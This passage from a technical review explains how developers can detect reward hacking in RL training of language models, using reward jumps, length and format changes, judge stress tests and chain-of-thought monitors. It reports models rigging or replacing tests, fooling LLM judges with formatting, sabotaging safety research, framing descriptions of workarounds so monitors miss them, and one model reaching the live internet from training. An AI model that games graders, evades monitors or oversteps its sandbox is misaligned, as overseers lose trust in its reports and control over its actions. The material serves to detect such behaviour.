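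In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive a more general condition for growth that allows for this. They consider the share of exploits among the responses that a grader accepts. One part of the pressure on this share never lowers it and gets stronger as exploits become more common, so exploitation can speed up its own growth. Another part can raise or lower the share, depending on whether the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct answers. If this part opposes exploitation strongly enough, the share shrinks.

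### A jump on questions the policy had never seen

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a jump in reward that appeared by accident. The project aimed to teach models to decline unanswerable questions without losing their skill at mathematics and general questions. Su used GRPO to train each of four models with four different mixtures of rewards, for a total of 16 runs. The general questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require several facts. The judge, GPT-4o, compared each response with a reference answer using long grading instructions.

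Su also tested the models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions not used in training. Nothing unusual happened in 15 of the 16 runs. In the other run, which trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only on HotpotQA, judged accuracy on SimpleQA stayed near 5% for about 400 steps and then climbed to about 95% within a few hundred more. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose from about 30% to 95% over the same period.

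To test whether the answers were right, Su checked whether each response contained the reference answer or its main words. In a sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, the judge marked 31.3% of responses correct, but only 6.7% passed this check. Before training, the figures were 5.3% and 8.0%, so the policy had learned no new facts. Word matching can miss a correct paraphrase, but on the untrained model it rejected few of the responses the judge had marked correct, so missed paraphrases can't explain a difference this large.

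The change was in the style of the responses, which were longer and full of headings, bold text and bullet points. Many also contained an invented section called "Key context". On HotpotQA, 59% of responses had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run.

Su then had GPT-4o grade the same responses five times. The SimpleQA score stayed between 32% and 34%, and at least 95% of responses got the same grade every time. This rules out an unlucky round of grading, but it doesn't show that the grades are right, because a biased judge could make the same errors each time.

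In a direct test of the bias, GPT-4o reformatted several models' responses with headings and bullet points, under instructions not to change the answers, and the judge graded them again. The untrained model's SimpleQA score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and two other trained models gained about as much. The suspect model gained 10 points on SimpleQA but lost 4 on HotpotQA. When a newer model did the reformatting, the suspect model's scores fell on both benchmarks, while the models that had not exploited the judge gained 12 to 17 points.

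Su concludes that the suspect model had already found nearly the best style for this judge. Three of the four comparisons fit that explanation, but the fourth, a 10-point gain, does not. Another weakness is that the rewriting model may have added correct facts, and Su doesn't report how many rewritten responses contained the reference answer. The word matching is stronger evidence of exploitation than the reformatting.

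The size of the exploit is also uncertain. The curve reached about 95%, but the sample at the end of training gave 31.3%. Sampling noise on 150 questions is far too small to explain the difference. The two figures may come from different checkpoints or settings, or the policy may have lost part of the exploit, but Su doesn't say which. Both figures are far above the share of responses that contained the right answer.

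Su later replaced the grading instructions with a five-line prompt that tells the judge to check only whether the response means the same as the reference answer. Many further runs showed no sign of the exploit. This is encouraging, but 15 of the 16 runs with the old judge were also clean. The new judge also grades both training and evaluation, as the old one did, so an exploit could again go unnoticed in judged accuracy.

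Su tested the model on held-out SimpleQA questions but graded the answers with the same judge used in training. The SimpleQA score was therefore not a gold score, and the exploit looked like general improvement.

### Abrupt changes in behaviour

Researchers had observed abrupt exploitation before it became a common concern with language models. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin and playing an Atari game. They trained agents of increasing size on each. With five of the nine reward functions, larger agents earned less true reward, and in four of those cases true reward fell abruptly once the agents passed a certain size.

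In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a busy highway. The developers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small agents merged, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger agents stopped on the ramp and never merged. Average speed rose because the cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the stopped car never finished its commute.

These transitions appear as model size increases, not over training time, and each point on the curve is a separately trained agent. When Pan and colleagues varied training length in the Atari game, true reward first rose with the proxy and then declined. Their results therefore show that a somewhat more capable agent can prefer an entirely different strategy, and that the trend among weaker agents may not predict it, but they don't show that such a jump will occur within a single run.

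A jump in exploitation can also coincide with changes outside the training task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported such changes in models trained on the company's own coding tasks. The models had learned about ways to cheat from their prompts or from synthetic documents. One way was to end the program with a success code before any test ran. As Golechha, Black and Bloom summarise the finding in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models that discovered the exploits then misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. Some sabotaged safety research or pretended to share their developers' aims.

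Two attempts to reproduce this with openly available models found similar but weaker or less consistent results. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found that their models learned to exploit tests in most set-ups, but that the models' wider misbehaviour varied. After training on synthetic documents, the models that exploited the tests misbehaved in 6% to 13% of evaluation trials on average. Most of the increase came from one scenario in which a model could frame a colleague for misconduct.

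In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Misbehaviour rose as the models began to exploit the tests, but not in runs where the models never learned to do so. All the runs used the same recipe, so training alone can't explain the difference. However, when the prompt included a statement that exploiting the tests was acceptable, the models exploited them without the large rise in misbehaviour.

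*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, reports that the effect was almost absent. They trained two large open models on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks without telling the models about the exploits. Both learned to exploit the tasks often, but their scores on the evaluations from MacDiarmid and colleagues changed little. A developer who sees a jump has good reason to run such evaluations on that checkpoint, but a clean result doesn't rule out exploitation as the cause of the jump.

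### Jumps with innocent causes

The growth model applies to any behaviour that earns more reward than the alternatives, including a correct method that the policy uses very rarely at first, so honest learning can produce the same curve. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. It introduces a small programming language for puzzles in which a machine sorts robots by their coloured tape. A 4-billion-parameter model failed one family of these puzzles in all 128 attempts.

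Rewarding only complete solutions failed because every rollout received zero reward, leaving no differences for GRPO to learn from. Sun and colleagues therefore first gave partial credit for each test passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions after about 100 steps. For about 450 steps, the policy solved fewer than 1% of puzzles. Then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%, and it could also solve puzzles from outside the training set. Programs in the puzzle language can only read, add and route coloured tape, so they could not tamper with the grader.

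In a second experiment, the same kind of model wrote programs to simulate bouncing balls. Its success rate jumped to about 70% near step 200. Afterwards it also solved 60% to 70% of problems in several new combinations of the trained skills, up from almost none.

Gaps in the difficulty of the training tasks can cause such plateaus. Huang, Wen and colleagues studied this in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), both in theory and by training models to multiply numbers of different lengths. When the lengths increased gradually, learning each one made the next learnable, and the models improved steadily. When the mix skipped from short numbers to much longer ones, the models made no progress on the harder problems for a long time, then improved abruptly, if at all.

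A jump can also occur without a change in the policy. Suppose the policy solves 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If developers raise the share of easy tasks from half to three quarters, average reward rises at once from 50% to 65%. Such changes are common. For example, Yudelson and Ivanov varied their task mix during training because the policy mastered some tasks sooner than others.

Repairing the grader has a similar effect. If a policy answers 60% of questions correctly but the grader wrongly rejects a fifth of those answers, reward is 48%. Fixing the fault raises it to 60%. Changing the reward formula can also move the curve. When Sun and colleagues stopped giving partial credit, the same programs earned less. The opposite change would have raised reward and looked like a breakthrough.

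### Telling the causes apart

Without some outside knowledge of which answers are correct, developers cannot tell from the training record whether a jump in reward comes from correct answers or exploits. Moya and colleagues prove this for a grader that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones. Training depends only on the grades, so the prompts, responses, grades and model weights would follow the same pattern whether the accepted responses were all correct or included exploits. Developers have to get this knowledge by checking some responses themselves or with another grader.

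| Cause of the jump | Usual duration | Result with an independent grader on a fixed set of tasks | Tasks that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Tens or hundreds of steps | No gain, or a loss | Often easy and hard tasks together |
| Real learning | Tens or hundreds of steps | A similar gain | Usually the easier unsolved tasks first |
| Changed task mix | One step | No gain | None |
| Repaired grader | One step | No gain | Those where the old grader rejected correct answers |

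The quickest way to check a sudden jump is to look for a changed setting in the run's change log. In the growth model with k = 0.02, an exploit takes 220 steps to go from 10% to 90%, and even Prime Intellect's much faster exploits took about 20 steps to rise from near zero to half of responses. A jump completed in a single step is therefore more likely to come from a changed setting than from the policy. Running the checkpoints from before and after the jump on the same tasks, with the same grader, will show whether the policy changed.

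For a slower jump, developers should read some of the top-scoring rollouts. This takes little effort once exploitation is common. At step 345 of the invented run, exploits make up 71% of passing rollouts, so a random ten will almost certainly include several. At step 116 the share is only 2.5%, and a reader would need to read about 120 passing rollouts for a 95% chance of finding one. The reader also has to recognise the exploit. A programmer will easily spot a rigged test function, but a confident answer with an invented "Key context" section may seem fine to anyone who doesn't check the facts.

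Regrading, like any gold score, helps only if the new method doesn't share the old one's weakness. Su learned almost nothing about correctness from five more verdicts by the same judge, while a simple search for the reference answer revealed the problem. Developers should regrade rollouts from before and after the jump, so that a constant difference in strictness between the two methods doesn't mislead them.

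It also helps to look at which tasks the model got better at. After the jump in the bouncing-ball experiment, the model of Sun and colleagues solved 70% to 85% of basic problems but fewer than 10% of hard ones, as one would expect from a new but limited skill. An exploit that overwrites the tests works equally well on both. Similar gains on basic and hard problems are therefore suspicious, as are gains that training could hardly have produced. For example, Su's model did well on obscure facts it had no opportunity to learn.

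The opposite pattern doesn't rule out exploitation by a policy, because some exploits work only on certain tasks. Yudelson and Ivanov designed one set of tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them. Both models still found one, which was to replace the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reports success. It didn't become their main method.

Comparisons of this kind should use groups of tasks rather than single prompts. In one continuation that Zhu and colleagues ran on 1,024 training prompts, about 120 prompts went from unsolved to solved, while 116 went from solved to unsolved. A developer who looked only at the newly solved prompts would have seen a breakthrough, although the total number solved barely changed.

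## What do changes in response length and format show?

Response length is one of the easiest signals to watch because developers can track it at every training step without a grader. It often changes when exploitation begins. In Su's experiment, for example, the model that fooled the judge wrote longer answers full of headings. But length also grows when a policy learns to work through harder problems or when the training objective favours long responses, and neither of these exploits the grader. A change in length is therefore a reason to examine the run more closely to find the cause.

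### Graders that reward length

Reward models learn from pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. The longer response is marked as better somewhat more often than not, and a reward model can learn this pattern instead of what makes an answer good. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the benefit of training came from length. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets using PPO, an older reinforcement learning method on which GRPO builds.

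On a set of web questions, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens during training, and reward rose by 0.82. Singhal and colleagues sorted the responses into groups by length, each 20 tokens wide, and compared rewards before and after training within each group. The gain within groups was only 0.02, or about 2% of the total. This estimate is rough because few of the trained model's answers were as short as the original model's. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept lengths closer together, 15% of the gain was independent of length. In ordinary training, that share was 27% for dialogue and 53% for technical questions, so the contribution of length varied widely between tasks.

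Next, they replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. Language models acting as raters preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. Any preference the raters had for length can't fully explain this result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer text (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time. Training for length evidently changed other features of the model's writing too.

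The bias is hard to remove from the preference data. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the web questions so that longer answers did not win more often, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13. But the reward model's accuracy in predicting preferences also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is little better than guessing. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a reward model to give two scores, one correlated with length and one not, and uses only the second in reinforcement learning. The resulting policies were rated higher than others whose responses were the same length. The paper also uses average length to measure how much a policy exploits its reward model, which is reasonable if length bias is the reward model's main flaw.

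A more recent experiment shows the policy exploiting length during training. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) uses a reward model that learns to recognise human-written responses. In one run, the researchers froze this reward model, and average length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens. In a matched run, they kept retraining it as the policy changed, and length rose only from 553 to 648. Both runs started from the same kind of model, so most of the growth in the first run probably came from a weakness in the frozen reward model that retraining would have corrected.

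Rubrics can reward length even when no criterion mentions it. Mahmoud and colleagues classified about 13,000 criteria and found that 90% of the total weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only about 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. During training, responses became much longer. The share of criteria they met for containing something rose from 28% to 43%, while the share they met of the other criteria fell from 52% to 50%. Responses also made more factual claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, and they didn't test whether a different mix of criteria would have kept responses short.

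*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model's answers became four times as long after it was trained on medical rubrics. Its score on a medical benchmark's detailed rubrics, the kind of score that training maximised, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate physician-written criteria, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

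When the researchers cut the length of answers by 42%, the score on the physicians' criteria did not recover, which suggests that the欠 advice was not simply lost in the extra text. Ordinary rubric training gives credit for each criterion separately, so a policy can miss the most important advice and make up the points elsewhere. The researchers recovered a third of the loss by grouping the same criteria, without changing their wording, and giving credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it.

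They also edited the untrained model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A policy trained on this reward will write longer answers, but the length is a symptom of the exploit, and removing the extra length would not remove the exploit.

### How averaging favours long wrong answers

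Length can also grow for a reason that has nothing to do with the grader. GRPO turns each rollout's advantage into an update by way of a loss, the quantity that the optimiser reduces. The original formula averages this loss over the tokens of each response and then averages over the responses. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that each token therefore receives this weight:

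weight per token = advantage of the response ÷ number of tokens in the response

Suppose a group contains two correct answers and two wrong ones. With rewards of 1 and 0, the correct answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The last column shows the result when the formula divides by a constant (1,000) instead of by each response's length.

| Response | Advantage | Weight per token in original GRPO | Weight per token with a constant divisor |
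|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 200 tokens | +1 | +0.005 | +0.001 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −1 | −0.005 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

Both wrong answers earned the same reward, but original GRPO penalises each token of the short one five times as heavily as each token of the long one, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Among correct answers, training favours the short ones. The policy has not exploited the grader, because the long wrong answer earned no reward.

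The net effect on average length is less obvious. In the table, the boost to the short correct answer exactly offsets the penalty on the short wrong one. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues on similar grounds that the bias is modest in GRPO, though more serious in a related method, GSPO. It also reports that length tends to fall when most answers are correct and rise when most are wrong.

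Liu and colleagues tested a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. With both versions, responses got longer as reward rose. With the original, they kept getting longer after reward gains slowed. Dr. GRPO largely stopped this and made wrong answers on the benchmarks much shorter. However, it also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the length term.

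Smaller studies report similar results. *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a critique, compares two versions of a simpler fine-tuning method and reports longer outputs from the version that also learned from wrong answers. In *R²PO* (2026), correct answers to school mathematics questions stayed at about 212 tokens over 100 steps of GRPO, while wrong answers grew from 281 to 295. This matches the predicted pattern, but the test used only 100 questions, and a change of 14 tokens among the few wrong answers could easily be chance.

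PPO implementations can have the same bias as GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source ones and found that all of them divided by response length, although the PPO formula does not, so a developer may have this bias without knowing it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, sensibly recommends checking the averaging when length rises slowly and accuracy stays flat. But it attributes the problem to averaging over all the tokens in a batch and recommends averaging within each response first, which is the step that causes the bias in Liu and colleagues' analysis. Their account is better, because dividing by the batch's total token count gives tokens from long and short responses in that batch the same weight for the same advantage.

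### Longer reasoning that helps

Some growth in length reflects useful reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained without first showing it worked examples, wrote steadily longer responses as it got better at mathematics. Many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason. That interpretation is plausible because, when a grader checks only the final answer, extra text raises the reward only if it makes that answer more likely to be right. It also fits the experiments of Liu and colleagues, in which length rose with reward even after they had corrected the averaging.

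Still, longer reasoning isn't always better. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero reconsidered its work more often than its base model did, but that the responses in which it did so were not necessarily more accurate.

Hard problems also make the averaging bias stronger. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) notes that a harder training set produces more wrong rollouts, which adds pressure toward long responses until the policy can solve most of the questions. When a developer moves to harder tasks, length may therefore rise because the tasks need more steps, because more answers are wrong, or both. The average length over all rollouts can't separate these causes. If accuracy is flat and only wrong answers are getting longer, the averaging is a likely cause. If the policy is solving problems it used to fail, and its correct solutions to them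 are long, the extra reasoning is probably useful.

### When responses get shorter

Exploitation can also make responses shorter, when a shortcut earns the reward without a full solution. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a judge compared each response with a reference answer. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence from the starting model surged. This was a clear case of exploitation, because the policy had learned to write only an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with no answer, and the judge marked it correct. In later tests, the same judge accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer to 67% of the questions in one set.

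Other collapses are harder to classify. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) rewarded a model for labelling content correctly, and its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, sometimes with no real substance. The paper calls this reward hacking. That description fits if moderators need reasons for each decision, but if only the label matters, the policy may simply have stopped writing text that didn't help.

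*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model to predict which of two research ideas would do better. Late in training, response length jumped and reward fell sharply. Length then dropped to 9 tokens, just enough for the required format and the answer, and reward returned to about its earlier level. The researchers regard this as a clear case of reward hacking because the model no longer reasoned. But the recovery in reward suggests that the earlier reasoning had added little to its accuracy. A gold score on new pairs of ideas would show whether the model still made sound predictions, and cutting the reasoning short at earlier checkpoints would show whether it had ever depended on it.

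Responses can become too short or too long on the same task, depending on the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about sound recordings. With ordinary GRPO, responses shrank almost to nothing. Adding a rubric for reasoning quality without a length penalty made them grow without limit. With both the rubric and the penalty, length stayed stable.

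The averaging in GRPO can also make responses too short. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trained a model to list the objects in crowded images, where one rollout could be ten times as long as another. Early in training, short lists were more likely to have a positive advantage, and the averaging gave each token in a short list about ten times the weight of a token in a long one. This pushed the policy toward listing too few objects. Its output got worse at the intended task because of how the loss was averaged, so a better grader would not have fixed the problem.

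### The Evaluator Stress Test

Format can raise a judge's score in the same way as length. If headings and bullet points are earning the score, the score should drop when someone rewrites the answer without them. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turned this idea into a detector. Su's reformatting test works in the opposite direction, by adding format and looking for a rise. For each response, the Evaluator Stress Test proceeds as follows:

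1. The judge scores the original response.
2. Five rewrites change the format but keep the content, for example by removing headings or turning paragraphs into bullet points. They keep the number of tokens within 5% of the original, so that length doesn't affect the result.
3. Five other rewrites change the content but keep the format, by paraphrasing it or extracting its main points.
4. Automatic audits reject rewrites that stray too far from the original. One model measures how similar the two texts are, and another checks that each implies the other.
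5. The judge scores the remaining rewrites.

The test then compares the average loss of score from each kind of rewrite:

Δformat = original score − mean score of the format rewrites

Δcontent = original score − mean score of the content rewrites

G = Δformat ÷ (Δformat + Δcontent)

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The test flags a response when G is above 0.6, which means format accounts for most of the lost score.

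Suppose a judge gives a response 8.2 out of 10. The five format rewrites score 7.4, 6.9, 7.1, 6.8 and 6.8, an average of 7.0, and the content rewrites average 7.9. Then Δformat is 1.2, Δcontent is 0.3, and G is 1.2 ÷ 1.5, or 0.8, so the test flags the response. If the format rewrites had averaged 8.0 and the content rewrites 7.4, G would be 0.2 ÷ 1.0, or 0.2, and the response would pass.

Small random differences in grading can decide the result of this formula. Content rewrites that pass the audits mean nearly the same as the original, so a good judge should give them nearly the same score, and Δcontent will often be close to zero. If Δformat is 0.02 and Δcontent is 0.01, G is 0.67, and the test flags the response even though its format hardly affects the score. Δcontent can also be negative. Akter and colleagues state that G lies between 0 and 1, but in their own example of format exploitation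 Δformat is 0.31 and Δcontent is −0.12, which gives a G of about 1.6. The flag is still correct in that case, but G can't be read as a proportion.

### How well the stress test worked

Akter and colleagues tried the method under 32 conditions, combining four tasks, two model sizes, two training methods and two judges. They sampled responses at 10 checkpoints in each condition. People labelled 1,200 responses for signs of gaming, the authors' term for exploiting the judge, and found them in about 17%. The full detector also tracked whether the judge still agreed with human ratings and whether the reasoning behind correct answers was valid.

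The headline results are a precision of 74.2%, a recall of 78.6% and a false-positive rate of 6.2%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1, is 0.763. In the breakdown by task and judge, the "overall" row repeats the figures for summarisation graded by GPT-4, the best of the eight combinations, instead of averaging all eight. The mean F1 of the eight is 0.737. Another table gives the complete detector a precision of 71.7%, a recall of 75.2% and an F1 of 0.734, which are more credible as overall figures.

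The results for single conditions are much less certain. If Akter and colleagues spread the labels evenly, each condition had fewer than 40 labelled responses, of which six or seven showed gaming. Recall for each condition then has a standard error of roughly 15 percentage points, although the paper reports recall to a tenth of a point.

The test also depends on good rewrites. About 6% of the format rewrites failed their audits, and in those cases the false-positive rate rose to 18.3%. If 17% of responses are gamed and recall stays at 78.6%, fewer than half of the flags in those cases would be correct. Passing the audits doesn't guarantee a good rewrite either, since human reviewers judged only about 87% of a sample of rewrites to be equivalent to the originals. Stricter audits lowered the false-positive rate to 3.1% but reduced recall to 71.3%.

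Akter and colleagues report that the detector raised alarms a median of three checkpoints before human raters preferred the model's responses less than half the time. But the alarms they describe in detail, at checkpoints 3 and 4, came from the part of the detector that compares the judge with human ratings, not from the format rewrites. Their protocol also reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration, when the detector should raise no alarms. The lead time is therefore weak evidence that changes in format give early warning.

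The stress test is useful nonetheless. When the researchers removed it, the full detector's F1 fell from 0.734 to 0.694, a larger drop than from removing any other component. With three kinds of rewrite they had not used in development, such as reordering sentences, F1 was still 0.709.

The test's main limitation is that it misses most exploits that don't depend on format. On its own, it caught 76% of format-dependent exploits, but only 14% of confident falsehoods, 12% of responses that flattered the user by agreeing and 18% of invented citations. Rewriting a false claim as a bullet point doesn't change the claim, so a judge that accepted it before will probably accept it again. Comparing the judge's scores with human ratings caught about 70% of these cases, but this requires people to keep rating responses. A policy can also learn to evade the test. When Akter and colleagues fine-tuned models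 to do so, precision fell to 65.9% and the false-positive rate roughly doubled.

### Following up a change in length

Length alone was the weakest method in this comparison, with a precision of 52.1%, a recall of 54.8% and an F1 of 0.534. Flagging every response would have given an F1 of about 0.29, so length did carry some information. How much is unclear, because Akter and colleagues also report 0.534 for a different measure, the probability that a gamed response ranks above a clean one. Random ranking would score 0.5 on that measure, which would make length almost useless.

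Even on the more favourable figures, response length is a poor way to detect exploitation early in a run. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 10%, so most flags would be wrong while exploitation is still rare.

As with a jump in reward, a developer should first compare responses to the same tasks from before and after the change. The developer should then compare the lengths of correct and wrong answers and check how the training code averages its loss. If the averaging might be causing responses to grow longer, the developer can resume training from the earlier checkpoint with a constant divisor and see whether the growth stops.

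When a judge or reward model provides the reward, the developer can compare responses of similar length, as Singhal and colleagues did, to see whether the score has risen for any reason besides length. That reason may not be better quality, so the developer still needs a gold score or a careful reading of some responses.

Adding a length penalty at this stage can make response length a less useful signal, because a flat length curve is then little evidence that the policy isn't exploiting its grader. The penalty may save computing time and stop a policy from rambling, but the medical model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* was no better by the physicians' criteria when its answers were shorter.

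## What does reading the model's reasoning during training add?

A developer who sees reward, length or format change still has to find out why. Most current models write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the answer, and a policy that is about to rig a test often writes its plan there. Reading that text can show which exploit the policy uses and how often, sometimes while the reward curve looks normal. But a policy can use an exploit without mentioning it if the exploit requires no reasoning. A newer method, TRACE, handles such cases by measuring how much of the reasoning the policy needs and ignoring the reasoning's content.

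### From flags to a curve of exploit share

A run of 1,000 steps with 256 rollouts per step produces 256,000 rollouts, too many for people to read, so developers have a second language model, the monitor, read them. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical set-up. The monitor receives the problem and the policy's response, with instructions to check whether the reasoning proceeds step by step and whether the response relies on information that isn't in the question. It then writes a short analysis that ends with a verdict of genuine, hacking or unclear.

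Plotting the share of flagged rollouts at each step gives a curve, but not yet the exploit share, because the monitor misses some exploits and flags some clean rollouts. If r is its recall and f its false-positive rate, then:

flagged share = r × exploit share + f × (1 − exploit share)

Rearranging gives an estimate of the exploit share:

exploit share = (flagged share − f) ÷ (r − f)

The invented run below shows why reading the model's reasoning can be worthwhile. In this run, every exploit passes the grader, and the monitor has 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate.

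| Step | Solved honestly | Exploited | Training reward | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 0% | 40% | 2.0% |
| 200 | 45% | 5% | 50% | 5.9% |
| 300 | 40% | 20% | 60% | 17.6% |
| 400 | 30% | 40% | 70% | 33.2% |

Training reward rises in a straight line, with no jump to suggest exploitation. But after step 200 the policy solves fewer problems honestly, and exploits keep the reward rising. The flagged share grows throughout. At step 400 it is 33.2%, and the formula gives (0.332 − 0.02) ÷ 0.78, or 40%, which is the true exploit share. A gold score would also show the decline in honest solutions, but not what the policy was doing instead.

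Flags can reveal a rare exploit sooner than reward can. When the exploit share rises from 0.1% to 1% in the growth model for sudden jumps, noise hides the small gain in reward, even if a developer averages reward over 20 steps at each end of the rise. The flagged share, averaged the same way, rises by 0.7 percentage points with a standard error of 0.3, which suggests an increase but doesn't prove one.

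All this assumes the monitor's error rates stay the same, and they may not, since training changes how the policy writes. Suppose the exploit share doubles from 20% to 40% while recall falls from 80% to 40%. The flagged share then goes from 17.6% to 17.2%, and the curve looks flat. To guard against this, developers need trustworthy labels for a sample of rollouts at several checkpoints, including rollouts that the monitor passed. They also need to decide in advance how to count "unclear" verdicts, which may become more common if the reasoning gets shorter.

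### Monitors with and without the reasoning

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) announced a study by Baker and colleagues of reasoning models that exploited flaws in their training tasks. On coding tasks, the models subverted the tests meant to check their work. They often stated the plan openly in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and a second language model that read the reasoning could flag it. Monitoring also caught models deceiving users and giving up when a problem was too hard. Monitors that read the reasoning did better than those given only the outcome, according to Wang and colleagues' summary of the study.

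A line of code that skips a test looks the same whether it is a reasonable response to a broken test or an attempt to get a false pass, but a sentence in the model's reasoning may make the purpose clear. Without that sentence, a reviewer has to infer the purpose from the code alone, which OpenAI points out is impractical for 10,000 lines written by a better programmer.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a later paper by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, built a set of evaluations to measure the difference. It concludes that monitoring the reasoning is more effective than monitoring actions alone, and that most models are fairly but not perfectly monitorable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies these evaluations to a model released in September 2026. The monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received only the reasoning, only the actions and final outputs, or the whole record. OpenAI scored it with a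 measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-positive rate)

A monitor with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, as does one that flags nothing. Monitors with access to the reasoning scored substantially higher than those given only the actions, and they generally scored higher when the reasoning was longer.

The reasoning can mislead a monitor too. In the Impossible Coding Tasks evaluations, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to describe its workaround explicitly as a way to bypass the constraint. GPT-6 Astra often described the same sort of workaround as routine work to make the code modular, and the monitor was less likely to flag it. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but the effect on the curve is the same either way, because the monitor's recall drops.

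Conversely, some of GPT-5.6 Sol's rollouts on these tasks were clean by the grader's standard but looked suspicious to the monitor because the reasoning included temporary hacks that the model later removed, tuning to the test set, or timing tricks. Most definitions of a hack don't cover an exploit that the model tried and then removed, so developers should instruct the monitor to judge the final submission. They may still want to count abandoned attempts separately, since a policy that makes them has already learned how to exploit the grader.

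Most of GPT-6 Astra's overall decline on these evaluations came from writing less reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and sometimes none, which left the monitor with little to read. Developers can also rely less on the reasoning that recent models do write. When OpenAI told models to write their reasoning in a particular way, such as without certain keywords, GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of reasoning traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of its traces of that length, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%.

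### OpenAI's monitoring of training runs

By October 2026, OpenAI routinely monitored its frontier reinforcement learning runs. According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology publication, the monitoring covers every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers of checks (activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation), followed by a human response.

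NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a reviewer, a language model that reads an agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use to look for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. In frontier training runs, it does this at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. These runs go directly to the reviewer without first using activation probes, which are small classifiers that detect worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. The probes use little enough compute to screen large amounts of traffic, but they produce false alarms.

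If the reviewer flags something, the investigative agent looks at more of the record and can run code in an isolated environment to test what happened. For training runs, a further layer compares the transcript with outside evidence, such as network logs, before deciding whether to alert a person. In September, a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured DNS service, which looks up internet addresses. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

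This system looks for misbehaviour in individual rollouts and does not date the onset of proxy exploitation. A single sandbox escape matters however rare it is, so the system has to catch individual cases while keeping false alarms few enough for people to handle. A 1% false-positive rate would produce 2,560 false flags in a clean run of 256,000 rollouts, which helps to explain the layers of investigation behind the reviewer. A developer plotting a curve of exploit share can subtract that error rate if it stays constant, but a change in the rate would distort the curve.

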